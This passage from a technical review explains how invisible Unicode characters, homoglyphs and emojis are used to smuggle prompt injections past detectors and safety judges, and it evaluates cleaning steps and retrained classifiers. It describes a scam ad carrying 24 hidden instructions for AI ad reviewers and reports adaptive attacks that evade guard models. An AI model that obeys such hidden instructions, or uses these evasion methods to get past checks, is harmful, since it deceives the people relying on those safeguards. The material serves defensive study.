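The researchers think models are more likely to obey extracted text because it no longer includes signs that the instruction was hidden, such as the surrounding code. The low rates for the two longest formats are partly misleading, since some pages were too long for a model to handle. The commercial models followed only 5 instructions in 800 runs. In six cases, a model identified the instruction as malicious and obeyed it anyway.

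### A scam advertisement with 24 hidden instructions

*Fooling AI Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a website whose author combined altered characters with prompt injection. The page, which Unit 42 reported in December 2025, advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve the page.

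Some of the attempts used zero-width characters or homoglyphs, and another used a control character that reverses the direction of the text. The rest used methods including tiny letters, Base64 and translations into several languages. The author labelled the methods in the code as numbered layers.

This is the clearest published example of an attacker using character perturbations on an instruction meant for a language model, but nobody has shown that it worked. Unit 42 calls the case an ad review "bypass" in a heading, then states that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad-checking system. It also doesn't identify any ad checker that processed the page. Even if one had approved the page, the 24 attempts would make it hard to tell whether the altered characters were the reason.

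Unit 42 explains the repetition as a way to improve the odds, since a single attempt that gets past the security tool may be enough. Repetition helps if the tool removes only the instructions it recognises and passes on the rest of the page, but it hurts the attacker if the tool rejects the whole page after one detection. At least one version on the page was hidden only by its font size, so a detector reading the text would receive it in plain letters.

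Such attempts also seem unusual. In the attacks Unit 42 has observed on the web, the instructions mostly rely on persuasion, for example by claiming special authority or posing as a security update.

### What providers do about the characters

*Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives customers two options. They can run their own code to remove tag characters before the text reaches the model, or configure Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's commercial guardrail, to block text that contains them.

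The second option uses a feature called denied topics. A customer describes a subject and adds a few sample phrases, and the guardrail blocks or reports matching text. AWS suggests one topic for tag characters and another for tag characters in UTF-16, a format that stores each of them as a pair of numbers. It warns that denied topics don't remove the characters from the text and that customers should test for false positives. For example, a harmless email with a Welsh flag emoji could be flagged because that emoji contains tag characters.

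The suggested settings appear to contain a mistake. The five sample pairs for the UTF-16 topic decode to code points between U+E0120 and U+E017F, which are variation selectors rather than tag characters. The topic's written definition gives the correct range for tag characters, so the guardrail may still recognise them, but AWS publishes no detection rate for either topic. Customers who copy the settings should test them on real tag characters first.

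AWS expects customers to set up this protection themselves. *Prompt injection security*, a page in its Bedrock documentation, likewise advises them to test their applications regularly and offers Guardrails as an aid. An application on Amazon's platform therefore may not remove or block tag characters, even though the tools to do so exist.

Microsoft says that Defender for Office 365 still flags emails with tag characters, and it recommends removing the characters before an AI assistant processes a message. Azure Prompt Shield is a separate product, so this doesn't show how it handles them. According to Mindgard, Microsoft acknowledged the weaknesses that Hackett and colleagues found in Prompt Shield, but that doesn't mean it has fixed them.

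Google says that its internal attack teams constantly test Gemini and that it rewards outside researchers who report vulnerabilities. These are general commitments that don't mention invisible characters. In the homework test, though, Gemini models followed instructions written in tags, so any filtering Google applied to those requests didn't stop the hidden text from reaching the models.

Hackett and colleagues independently tested only one of these commercial filters, Azure Prompt Shield. They didn't test the scanners sold by Amazon, Google or the security company Lakera, and their Azure results don't show how well those products work. Microsoft's 99% figure for Defender and ActiveCampaign's claim of identical verdicts come from the companies themselves. Customers can get a first indication of how a filter handles invisible characters by submitting the same messages with and without them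 and comparing the verdicts, as ActiveCampaign says it did.

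## What does cleaning the text before detection fix, and what does it damage?

Software can rewrite a message into plainer characters before a detector scores it, so that fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding becomes "funding". Microsoft advises removing tag characters before an AI assistant processes a message. Other cleaning steps deal with full-width letters, look-alike alphabets and the formats in which emails and web pages store text. All of these steps can also damage legitimate text. For example, a rule that repairs a disguised English word can misspell a Persian one.

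### From raw message to classifier

The software first decodes the message. HTML lets a page write a character as a number in ordinary digits, and email has similar conventions. A filter that looks for zero-width spaces before decoding may find only digits and punctuation.

The second step removes or flags invisible characters. Most of them have the Unicode property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, which marks characters that programs should not display unless they explicitly support them. Zero-width characters, soft hyphens, variation selectors, tags and direction controls all have it. Backspace and other old control characters don't, so they need a separate rule.

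NFKC comes third and merges two kinds of equivalent text defined in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026). Canonically equivalent text looks the same but uses different code points, such as "Ç" stored as one character or as a "C" followed by a cedilla. Compatibility equivalents can look different, such as a full-width "ｆ" and an ordinary "f", or a circled 1 and a plain 1. NFKC breaks each character into its parts, puts any accents in a fixed order, and rejoins letters and accents where a combined character exists.

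NFKC doesn't change ASCII text (the basic keyboard characters), so it can't repair "fund1ng" or "gnidnuf". It also leaves zero-width spaces and tag characters in place, so these have to be removed in a separate step, which should come first. If an invisible character is between a "u" and a separate diaeresis, NFKC can't join them into "ü", and removing the character afterwards leaves text that is no longer in standard form.

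A related mapping, NFKC_Casefold, covers the second and third steps at once. It applies NFKC, removes default-ignorable characters and turns capitals into small letters. Running NFKC and then an ordinary lower-casing function isn't equivalent, because neither removes the invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium designed NFKC_Casefold for comparing identifiers, such as user names, and a detector may need information that the mapping erases. For example, a rule that looks for commands in capital letters would never match the mapped text.

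The fourth step replaces look-alike letters, and the fifth passes the result to the classifier.

### Replacing look-alike letters

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) provides separate data for look-alikes such as the Cyrillic "і", which NFKC leaves alone. The data maps each character to a prototype, a standard representative of everything that looks like it. The basic procedure has four steps:

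1. Split accented characters into letters and accents (a form of normalization called NFD).
2. Remove default-ignorable characters.
3. Replace each character with its prototype.
4. Apply NFD again.

The result is the text's skeleton. Two strings with the same skeleton are confusable, so comparing skeletons helps reject a user name that imitates an existing one.

A detector, however, would have to read the skeleton as ordinary text instead of using it to compare two names. The Unicode Consortium likens skeletons to hashcodes (values that programs use for comparison) and says they aren't intended for display. For example, a skeleton replaces the digit 1 with a lowercase "l", which repairs "1oan" but turns "fund1ng" into "fundlng" and a harmless "11 May" into "ll May".

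The look-alike data and NFKC also map some characters to different letters. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a post by the blogger paultendo, lists the conflicts among the data's roughly 6,565 mappings. One is the long s of old printing, "ſ", which NFKC turns into "s" and the look-alike data into "f". No fixed order of the two steps can correctly turn "buſineſs" in a digitised old book into "business" and "ſunding" in a suspicious email into "funding". Paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc* found that most implementations follow the Unicode procedure, which uses NFD instead of NFKC, so many systems avoid the conflict.

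Applying the look-alike data to every letter would also ruin Russian text, since many Cyrillic letters have Latin doubles. A more careful cleaner can restrict the replacement to words that mix alphabets. The Unicode test for this takes the set of scripts $S(c)$ in which each character $c$ of a word $w$ occurs, and finds what the sets have in common:

$$R(w) = \bigcap_{c \in w} S(c)$$

A word $w$ mixes scripts if $R(w)$, the set of scripts that contain all its characters, is empty. "Fundіng" with a Cyrillic "і" mixes scripts because no script contains all seven letters. The test counts digits and punctuation as part of every script, and it treats the usual Japanese mixture of characters as one writing system.

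This test misses words written entirely in look-alikes. Cyrillic has a look-alike for every letter in "scope", so "ѕсоре" passes. The Unicode Consortium warns that searching for such words directly would cause many false alarms, because so many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings have a possible look-alike in the other alphabet.

### What each step repairs

| Alteration | Remove invisible characters | NFKC | Replace look-alikes | Final text |
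|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag or zero-width character inside the word | Repairs it | No effect | No effect | funding |
| Full-width letters | No effect | Repairs it | Not needed | funding |
| Cyrillic "і" | No effect | No effect | Repairs it | funding |
| Accents | No effect | No effect | No effect | fündïng |
| Digit for a letter | No effect | No effect | Makes the 1 an "l" | fundlng |
| Reversed word | No effect | No effect | No effect | gnidnuf |
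| Spaces between letters | No effect | No effect | No effect | f u n d i n g |
| Extra visible letter | No effect | No effect | No effect | ofunding |
| Scrambled letters with direction controls | Removes the controls only | No effect | No effect | Scrambled word |
| Extra letter with a backspace | No effect | No effect | No effect | Extra letter remains |
| Hidden encoding | Deletes the message | No effect | No effect | Nothing |

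Other cleaning steps can repair some of the remaining alterations. A cleaner can strip accents, as BERT's rules do, though this also changes correctly spelled French. To repair scrambled letters, it has to work out their display order before it removes the control characters. The full version of the Unicode skeleton procedure starts with this calculation. For a backspace, the cleaner has to delete both the backspace character and the letter before it.

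Reversed words, digits used as letters and spaced letters are harder to undo because every character is ordinary. A program would need a dictionary or a language model to recognise the intended word, and it would sometimes change a product code by mistake. Unicode cleaning also can't remove an extra visible letter, although the tokenizer-based defence from the TokenBreak study recovered many of the lost detections.

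### Cleaning one copy or both

An application usually holds two copies of an incoming email, one for the detector and one for the target model. It can clean either or both, and the best choice for a perturbed word can be the wrong one for a hidden encoding:

| Copy cleaned | Perturbed word | Hidden encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's only | The detector can read the word. The target model receives the altered version. | The detector receives no trace of the message. The target model may decode it. |
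| Target model's only | The detector receives fragments. The target model receives a repaired instruction. | The detector may notice odd characters. The target model receives nothing. |
| Both | Both can read the word. | Neither receives the message. |

If an application cleans only the detector's copy of an email, the detector misses the hidden instruction, as it did with emoji smuggling. It correctly labels the remaining text benign, and the application then forwards the original email with the hidden instruction intact.

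Cleaning only the target model's copy of the text stops this attack, but it helps attacks that disguise an instruction by altering its characters. The detector receives the uncleaned text and misses the altered instruction, which the cleaner then repairs before it reaches the model.

If the application removes the characters from both the detector's copy of the text and the target model's copy, instructions hidden in those characters never reach the target model, even if the detector misses the attack. If the attacker has instead perturbed visible instructions, cleaning can at best return the detector to its baseline miss rate, the rate for unaltered text. In the tests by Hackett and colleagues, that would have cut Prompt Guard's miss rate from about 70% to under 1%, but that of Protect AI's first version only from 77% to about 62%. The target model would then receive the missed instructions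 in plain words, which may be easier to follow than the altered ones.

Cleaning might even have made Protect AI's second version miss more injections, because on average that version caught perturbed injections more often than plain ones. To keep any evidence that strange characters provide, an application can score both the original and the cleaned text and block the message if either score is too high.

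Some applications have to pass the original characters to the target model, for example because the user wants a Persian letter translated. They can decode the hidden characters and score the result separately. If $c$ is the cleaned text and $h$ the decoded message, the guardrail blocks the email when

$$\max\{s(c),\, s(h)\} \ge t$$

A second score gives the detector another chance to raise a false alarm, but ordinary emails contain no hidden message to score. Tags are straightforward to decode, but for zero-width binary the software has to guess which character stands for zero and how many digits make up a letter. An attacker can invent another code, so decoding can't replace a rule that removes or flags long runs of invisible characters.

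Where an application uses NFKC and look-alike replacement matters less than where it uses deletion. These two methods replace characters instead of removing them, so the application can apply them to the detector's copy alone. The detector then receives "funding" while the target model receives the same word as "ｆｕｎｄｉｎｇ". A wrong replacement can still mislead the detector, as with the long s, which is another reason to score the original text too.

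### A sanitizer with gaps

Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, describes a working sanitizer in unusual detail. The framework is a security-hardened version of OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a personal AI assistant to chat services and models. Its sanitizer performs five operations on text from untrusted sources before that text enters the model's prompt:

1. It replaces the control characters U+0000 to U+001F, except the tab, with a visible replacement symbol.
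2. It removes the direction controls U+202A to U+202E and U+2066 to U+2069.
3. It removes the zero-width characters U+200B to U+200D, U+2060 and U+FEFF.
4. It labels as user content any line that begins like a new turn in the conversation, for example with the name of the system or the assistant.
5. It inserts a zero-width character before any line of three backticks, the mark that opens or closes a block of code, so that untrusted text can't end a quoted block early.

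The design rightly passes the cleaned text to the target model. It repairs "funding" when a zero-width space splits the word. But the list contains no tag characters, variation selectors or soft hyphens, so fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding passes through unchanged, as does a whole instruction written in tag characters. The design also has no NFKC or look-alike step, so it doesn't change full-width or Cyrillic letters.

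The first operation conflicts with the fourth and fifth because its range includes the line break, U+000A. If the code follows the published description, every message becomes a single line before the sanitizer looks for lines with a suspicious beginning, so it would find one only at the start of the text. The code may exempt line breaks even though the description doesn't mention it.

The fifth operation adds zero-width characters, which the third removes. A later component that strips them will undo the protection, and a filter that treats them as a warning sign could flag the sanitizer's own output.

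Enclawed also has a separate function that reports signs of injection, including override commands in capitals, without changing the text. Cleaning the text first could let this function match commands broken up by zero-width spaces, but cleaning with NFKC_Casefold would make the all-capitals rule fail because it converts capitals to lowercase.

Metere reports that the framework passes all 356 of its own tests, 95 of them adversarial, but these cover everything from audit logs to network access. He gives no evasion rate or false positive rate for the sanitizer. He also says that it doesn't promise complete protection from prompt injection and aims only at the most common methods. (Metere's company sells a commercial product based on the framework.)

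### How much cleaning reduced compliance

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how cleaning affects the target model. Their benchmark imitates retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application searches a collection of documents and gives the best matches to a language model to use in its answer. The collection had 6,200 pages styled like social media, with instructions planted in five kinds of location. They tested two sizes of Llama 3, a Mistral model and a Qwen model, and every prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the retrieved text.

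Guo and Wei tested two kinds of cleaning. One, which they call sanitization, removes or neutralises hidden parts of the HTML. The other, normalization, applies NFKC and strips control characters. A third defence requires a citation for every sentence of the answer and regenerates sentences that lack one. The table shows the share of queries for which the model followed the planted instruction:

| Location of the instruction | No defence | HTML sanitization | Normalization | All three defences |
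|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

For zero-width characters, normalization cut compliance by two thirds, and HTML sanitization did nothing. For the first three locations, the pattern is reversed. An application that reads web pages therefore needs both. The average of 21.3% makes normalization look weak mainly because four of the five attacks don't depend on unusual characters.

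Guo and Wei say that normalization ("e.g., NFKC") removes zero-width characters and common homoglyphs, but NFKC alone removes neither. The zero-width result must come from stripping control characters. Cyrillic look-alikes would survive both steps, and the table has no separate row for them.

Guo and Wei also don't explain how the characters carried the instructions in the zero-width attacks. If the characters spelled out an entire instruction, 23.2% compliance is surprisingly high, since *Reverse CAPTCHA* found at most 1.1% without hints or tools. If they only split visible words, removing them should have made the instruction easier to follow, not harder. The size of the drop therefore can't be assumed to apply to either kind of attack.

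The experiment measured compliance rates with no prompt-injection detector in front of the model. The results are evidence that cleaning the target model's input can help, but they don't measure how many detections a classifier would regain.

Cleaning also reduced compliance with injected instructions on another 2,350 pages from real blogs, documentation and forums. Guo and Wei tested their original instructions and then a set adapted to get around the defences. Without any defence, compliance was 22.7% with the original instructions and 28.9% with the adapted ones. Normalization alone lowered those rates to 19.1% and 22.2%. All three defences together kept compliance at 5.4%.

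Cleaning the text slowed the system and worsened its results only slightly. Normalization added 5 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and HTML sanitization added 31. The two together lowered a common measure of search quality, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, from 0.462 to 0.450. The share of questions that the system could answer fell by about 2 percentage points.

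Guo and Wei also sorted the attacks that still succeeded. Plain instructions in the visible text made up 49% of them, and another 20% resembled the user's own question. The remaining 31% used zero-width or look-alike characters inside blocks of code. Normalization can miss these characters because the code formatting preserves them. Exempting code from cleaning protects programmers' code but gives attackers a place to put altered text.

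### Damage to legitimate text

Cleaning does the most damage in languages that need invisible characters, but Guo and Wei don't report results by language. In a Persian example from the Unicode Consortium, removing a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) changes the meaning from "a letter" to "names of". A Malayalam word for "eyewitness" becomes incorrect without the non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner (U+200D) for its first syllable to look right. Enclawed's sanitizer and NFKC_Casefold would each damage all three.

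Some emoji use the invisible characters that cleaning removes. A zero-width joiner can combine a woman and a rocket into a picture of an astronaut, and deleting it leaves two pictures. Without their tag characters, the flags of England, Scotland and Wales all become the same black flag.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* therefore recommends removing tag characters before text reaches the model, but targeting only suspicious sequences of zero-width characters. The Unicode rules for identifiers could help identify the legitimate ones. They allow a non-joiner where it separates two letters that would otherwise join, as in Persian, and either joiner in certain letter combinations of Indian scripts. A non-joiner in the English word "funding" meets neither condition. Almost every character of a message in zero-width binary would also fail, because a legitimate non-joiner needs suitable letters around it.

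The identifier rules still let some confusable text through. In Tamil, for example, which needs a joiner in only one case, most of the permitted sequences make no clear visible difference. A general-purpose cleaner would also need an exception for emoji, which these rules don't cover.

In Hebrew and Arabic, direction controls help a screen arrange text that also contains English names or numbers. Removing them can jumble the display, but a model still reads the letters in their stored order. An application can avoid most of this harm by cleaning only the copy sent to the model and showing the user the original. But the assistant's output can still appear jumbled if it quotes the cleaned message or bases a reply on it.

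NFKC changes visible text too. An interest rate of 5½% becomes "51⁄2%", because NFKC splits the fraction without adding a space, and 10⁶ becomes 106. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to lowercasing, which is useful for finding the core meaning but not always appropriate. For a lender, the risk of corrupting rates is a good reason to give the target model the original visible characters and keep the NFKC copy for the detector.

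Most source code is ASCII, so NFKC leaves it unchanged. Look-alike replacement can damage even ASCII code, since turning every 1 into an "l" would change variable names and numbers. NFKC can still break a program that contains full-width letters as test data. rurban's *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39*, a proposal for C++, points out that look-alike names confuse programmers and reviewers, not compilers. It suggests that compilers could warn about look-alikes, which would leave the code unchanged.

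### Removing, flagging or blocking

The right response to a strange character depends on which errors the application can tolerate. Removing the character lets the message through and requires no judgement about the sender, but it damages some legitimate text and erases the evidence unless the software records what it removed. Flagging preserves the text and leaves the decision to another component or a person. Blocking protects most, but it loses the whole message when the rule is wrong.

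The Unicode Consortium recommends handling a suspicious email address differently depending on where it appears. A service can refuse to register the address or allow an appeal, while a program can decline to turn it into a link in ordinary text or mark it with a wavy underline in an incoming email. For the sender's displayed name, the guidelines exclude the direction controls that can reorder surrounding text, but allow three simpler direction marks. They also limit accents to four in a row, which would catch letters with many stacked marks without affecting "fündïng".

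Rare characters are a weak warning sign on their own because attacks are rare too. Suppose that one email in 10,000 contains a prompt injection, half of the injections use invisible characters, and one harmless email in 1,000 contains such characters by accident. Only about 5% of the flagged emails would then be attacks:

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.5}{0.0001 \times 0.5 + 0.9999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.048$$

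These rates are invented, but Microsoft's rule for tags also matched mostly harmless mail until the phishing campaign began. Such a flag works better as one input to a decision than as a reason to block.

Invisible characters are a much stronger sign of an attack when considered in context. A zero-width joiner between two emoji is normal, and one inside an English word is odd but could come from careless copying. A run of tag characters that decodes to a sentence has few innocent explanations, though a teacher might hide a code in a homework assignment this way. An application that can tell these cases apart could leave the emoji alone, repair the word and block the sentence.

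## Do retrained or larger detectors hold up better?

Besides cleaning the text, developers can adapt the detector's tokenizer and training objective, train it on altered text, or replace it with a larger language model.

### A new tokenizer and training objective

Meta changed both the tokenizer and the training objective for Prompt Guard 2, released in 2025. Its documentation, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, describes a tokenizer modified to resist inserted whitespace and fragmented tokens. Meta probably made this change because, in 2024, spaces between letters hid almost every attack from version 1. The tokenizer settings Chester published show that the cleaning step deletes spaces and applies NFKC normalization, which turns "f u n d i n g" back into "funding" but leaves a Cyrillic "і" unchanged.

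A classifier normally learns by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. Meta added a second penalty, based on earlier research into recognising unfamiliar inputs. That research assigns each text $x$ an energy, computed here from the detector's raw numbers for "malicious" and "benign":

$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{z_m} + e^{z_b}\right)$$

The energy is strongly negative when at least one of the raw numbers is large. Meta penalises strongly negative energy on harmless training texts to discourage the detector from fitting them too closely, because a new application will receive other kinds of harmless text.

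Meta reports large gains on a private jailbreak benchmark and smaller ones in AgentDojo, the test environment for AI agents:

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2, 86M | Version 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 21.2% | 97.5% | 88.7% |
| AUC | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Attack prevention in AgentDojo | 67.6% | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Time per text | 92.4 ms | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms |

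Recall is the share of attacks that a detector catches. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text. For the AgentDojo row, Meta set each threshold so that the agent lost 3% of its usefulness.

Version 1 already had an AUC of 0.987, even though it caught only 21.2% of attacks at a low false positive rate, compared with 97.5% for the new version. This can happen if a small group of benign texts, little more than 1% of the total, outscored most of the attacks. A threshold high enough to exclude nearly all of that group would also exclude most attacks. The AUC implies that version 1 would have caught at least 86% of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate. The new version's main gain on this benchmark is therefore that very few benign texts now get very high scores, which matters a great deal for applications that can tolerate few false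 alarms.

Meta credits this gain to the training objective, not the tokenizer, and gives no separate result for altered characters, so the 97.5% is little evidence of how the detector handles words like fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding.

Prompt Guard 2 has a narrower task than version 1. It flags text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped the old "injection" label because it found that objective too broad to be useful. The lender's request for a recommendation therefore falls outside version 2's scope, even when it is written in plain letters.

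### Independent tests of Prompt Guard 2

*PIDS-Bench* tested Prompt Guard 2 and three other publicly available detectors at their default settings. The altered injections contained digits in place of letters, homoglyphs or zero-width characters. The benign texts were deliberately difficult, since they discussed security or resembled instructions:

| Detector | All injections caught | Altered injections caught | Difficult benign texts flagged |
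|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.9% | 32.4% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 42.0% | 48.4% | 18.0% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 85.8% | 90.6% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% |

Prompt Guard 2 missed about two thirds of the injections, altered or not. The 4.5-point difference could be chance, because there were only 405 altered texts. The altered texts are also a subset of the injections in the second column, not rewritten copies of the rest, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison. The new tokenizer may have protected the detector from these alterations, or the altered texts may have contained enough unaltered words to keep the verdict the same.

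The gap between 36.9% here and 97.5% in Meta's test has at least two causes besides the choice of attacks. Only 29% of the injections in *PIDS-Bench* explicitly tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, which is the kind of attack Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag. Meta also chose the threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate on its own benchmark, whereas *PIDS-Bench* used a threshold of 0.5.

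ProtectAI's second version caught a larger share of altered injections, as it did in the tests by Hackett and colleagues. The difficult benign texts don't show whether it treats strange characters as a sign of malice, because the researchers chose those texts for their subject matter and wording.

Chester published his tests in June 2025, shortly after Prompt Guard 2 came out. He found that ordinary punctuation inside a few words could make the detector misclassify text, as could the word-boundary trick described earlier. The detector rated one unaltered text 99.7% likely to be malicious, then rated a similar text with added punctuation 98.9% likely to be benign. Deleting spaces rejoins letters separated by spaces, but not letters separated by other characters.

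Chester didn't measure how often this works. He expects developers to put Prompt Guard 2 mainly in front of smaller models they run themselves, which may not understand the mangled text.

### Training on altered text

According to Damianakis and Psounis, detectors often classify only plain, mostly English text, and adversarial training includes few encoded or perturbed examples. Adding such examples works well on the alterations included in the training.

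*PIDS-Bench* trained three detectors on text that included the same kinds of alteration as the test. They caught between 96.5% and 98.8% of the altered injections. The detector that caught 96.5% only weighs words and pairs of words by how often they occur. It can't work out that "fund1ng" means "funding", so it must have relied on altered spellings that also occur in the training data, or on unaltered words nearby. A detector can therefore score well on familiar alterations without any general ability to read altered text.

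The three detectors also flagged between 38% and 47% of the difficult benign texts. The altered training examples may not be the cause, since the researchers trained no copies without them for comparison. Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem, because in one run of the best detector, 32.1% of these texts scored 0.9 or more.

Adding harmless texts that resemble attacks to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on similar texts the researchers had written, but many of the false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. Training on harmless text, like training on attacks, helped most with examples close to those in the training set.

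*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* compares familiar and unfamiliar alterations more directly. Its developers applied eight alterations to both harmful and benign training examples, including typing Russian on the wrong keyboard layout. For the keyboard alteration, an early version of the training program converted a few letters differently from the test program, and the resulting model missed 67.5% of the altered harmful requests. The developers then matched the two programs and rebalanced the training examples, and the released model missed 12.5%.

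The developers changed more than the letter conversion, so the full improvement can't be credited to that change. Still, the early result suggests that training on one version of an alteration may give little protection against a slightly different one. The released model also missed 30.7% of harmful requests after informal rewriting, which it hadn't seen in training, although such rewriting changes the wording as well as the characters.

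The developers reported that altering requests raised the detector's miss rate from 4.1% to 12.3% and its false-alarm rate from 5.3% to 13.9%. Over six rounds of adding training data, changes that reduced one kind of error on altered text repeatedly increased the other. The developers kept the model at 0.6 billion parameters throughout, so they can't tell whether the cause was the data or the model's limited size.

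Zero-width characters were among the eight alterations in the training data, but the developers did not test the model on them. How well the model handles them is therefore unknown.

Target models have a similar weakness when developers train them on a fixed collection of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection. In AgentDojo, standard attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, but when a search program developed attacks specifically for it, they succeeded 96% of the time.

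Nasr and colleagues note that training image classifiers on a prepared list of alterations also failed. Training has given meaningful protection only when, at every stage, a program searches for the alterations most damaging to the current model and adds them to the training data. Even then, it protects only against the kinds of alteration included in the search. Character changes seem well suited to this method, since a program can generate unlimited numbers of them with little computation, but none of the detectors above was trained this way.

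### Larger models from the same family

The results in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* allow a better test of Chester's suggestion that size helps a model read damaged words, because they include two families of guard models that each come in several sizes:

| Guard model | Harmful requests missed: clean, altered | Benign requests flagged: clean, altered | Typical response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 14%, 21% | 7%, 12% | 37 ms |
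| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 9%, 18% | 4%, 4% | 97 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 8%, 15% | 3%, 5% | 153 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6B | 12%, 31% | 3%, 5% | 17 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 10%, 21% | 3%, 3% | 72 ms |

The larger models missed fewer altered requests without flagging more benign ones. In the YuFeng family, the increase in misses after alteration also shrank with model size, from 19 points to 11. In the Qwen family, the increase was 7 points for both the smallest and the largest model, so the largest did better on altered text mainly because it did better on all text. Even the best of these models missed nearly twice as many requests after alteration as before.

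The extra accuracy came with about four times the response time in both families. The Russian test set is only indirect evidence about invisible characters.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested how well sixteen language models detect actual prompt injections, using 38,675 pairs of web pages with and without an attack. The highest-scoring of them wrongly flagged between 13.8% and 15.1% of the benign pages, far more than the 1% that Meta aimed for.

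Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection when carrying out a user's task. How well a model detects injections is therefore a poor guide to how safely it will act as an agent, but an application could still benefit from having the same model check a page before acting on it.

### Emojis inside words

Altered characters can also mislead language models that act as judges. *Emoji Attack* (Wei, Liu and Erichson, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) puts visible emojis inside words. An emoji between "fun" and "ding" stops the tokenizer from producing the usual token for "funding". The emoji's own meaning can also affect the judgment. Llama Guard tended to rate an offensive phrase as safer with a friendly emoji attached and less safe with a rude one.

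The judges in the study check a model's reply before the user receives it, so the results don't directly measure prompt-injection detection. To get past such a judge, an attacker has to get the target model to put emojis in its reply. Altering the text of an email is easier because the sender can choose its characters directly.

Wei and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, they inserted emojis at random positions within words in 1,432 existing harmful texts. In the other, they used 552 successful jailbreak prompts and asked GPT-3.5 to include emojis in its replies. The table shows the share of texts that each judge labelled unsafe:

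| Judge | Existing texts: plain, with emojis | Jailbreak replies: plain, with emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 81.3%, 39.0% | 44.9%, 31.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 79.1%, 55.9% | 56.7%, 45.7% |
| ShieldLM | 78.4%, 9.2% | 58.3%, 25.0% |
| WildGuard | 93.2%, 60.9% | 69.2%, 46.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3%, 84.3% | 54.3%, 46.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2%, 98.4% | 84.1%, 77.5% |
| Gemini | 91.3%, 92.5% | 62.7%, 56.7% |
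| Claude | 97.0%, 97.6% | 59.2%, 47.3% |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | 69.4%, 70.7% |
| o3-mini | Not tested | 65.4%, 56.9% |
| Average | 84.4%, 67.2% | 62.4%, 50.4% |

The first four judges are open models that their developers fine-tuned to assess safety. All four labelled far fewer of the existing texts unsafe when the texts contained emojis. Splitting words with spaces alone lowered the average share they labelled unsafe from 83% to about 60%, so new token boundaries explain a good part of the fall. The four commercial models in this experiment labelled at least as many texts unsafe as before, which supports the idea that large general-purpose models cope better with damaged words.

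For the jailbreak replies, the average share fell by 12 percentage points, and only DeepSeek's didn't fall. (The conference's lay summary of *Emoji Attack* puts the reduction at over 14%.) Some of this decline may have come from the replies rather than the judges. GPT-3.5 wrote new replies with emojis instead of adding emojis to the plain ones, and it may have written less harmful answers while following the extra instruction. Wei and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained no standard refusal phrases, but this method can't distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one.

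The study also includes no harmless replies, with or without emojis. GPT-3.5 labelled 84.3% of the study's texts unsafe with emojis and 58.3% without them. The emojis probably made it more likely to label any text unsafe, though it may instead have detected harmful content better in the altered texts than in the plain ones.

Cleaning the text with a language model first can also go wrong. In one example, Wei and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to remove unnecessary symbols from a harmful reply, and it produced a harmless sentence with a different meaning. The judges passed that sentence, so the application would have shown the user the original harmful reply.

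### Attackers who adapt

Most of the tests described so far use attacks chosen in advance, but an attacker can revise a text after each verdict. Nasr and colleagues automated this process with a language model that generated new versions of an injection. Their program received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt and kept the most promising versions.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target model, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's commercial filter, Model Armor. They succeeded 71% of the time against a fourth detector, PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues cite a Prompt Guard release from May 2025, so they probably tested version 2. More than 500 people also competed to attack these and other defences, and they found 123 successful injections under the strictest detector setting.

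The published example against Protect AI's detector uses ordinary letters and presents the harmful action as a routine step required by company policy. Many of the other successful texts also contained no obvious attempt to override the user, and the researchers argue that detectors can't flag such texts without blocking much more harmless material. Even a detector that read every altered character correctly would therefore remain vulnerable to an attacker willing to search for such texts. Reading altered characters better mainly stops an easy attack that requires no search.

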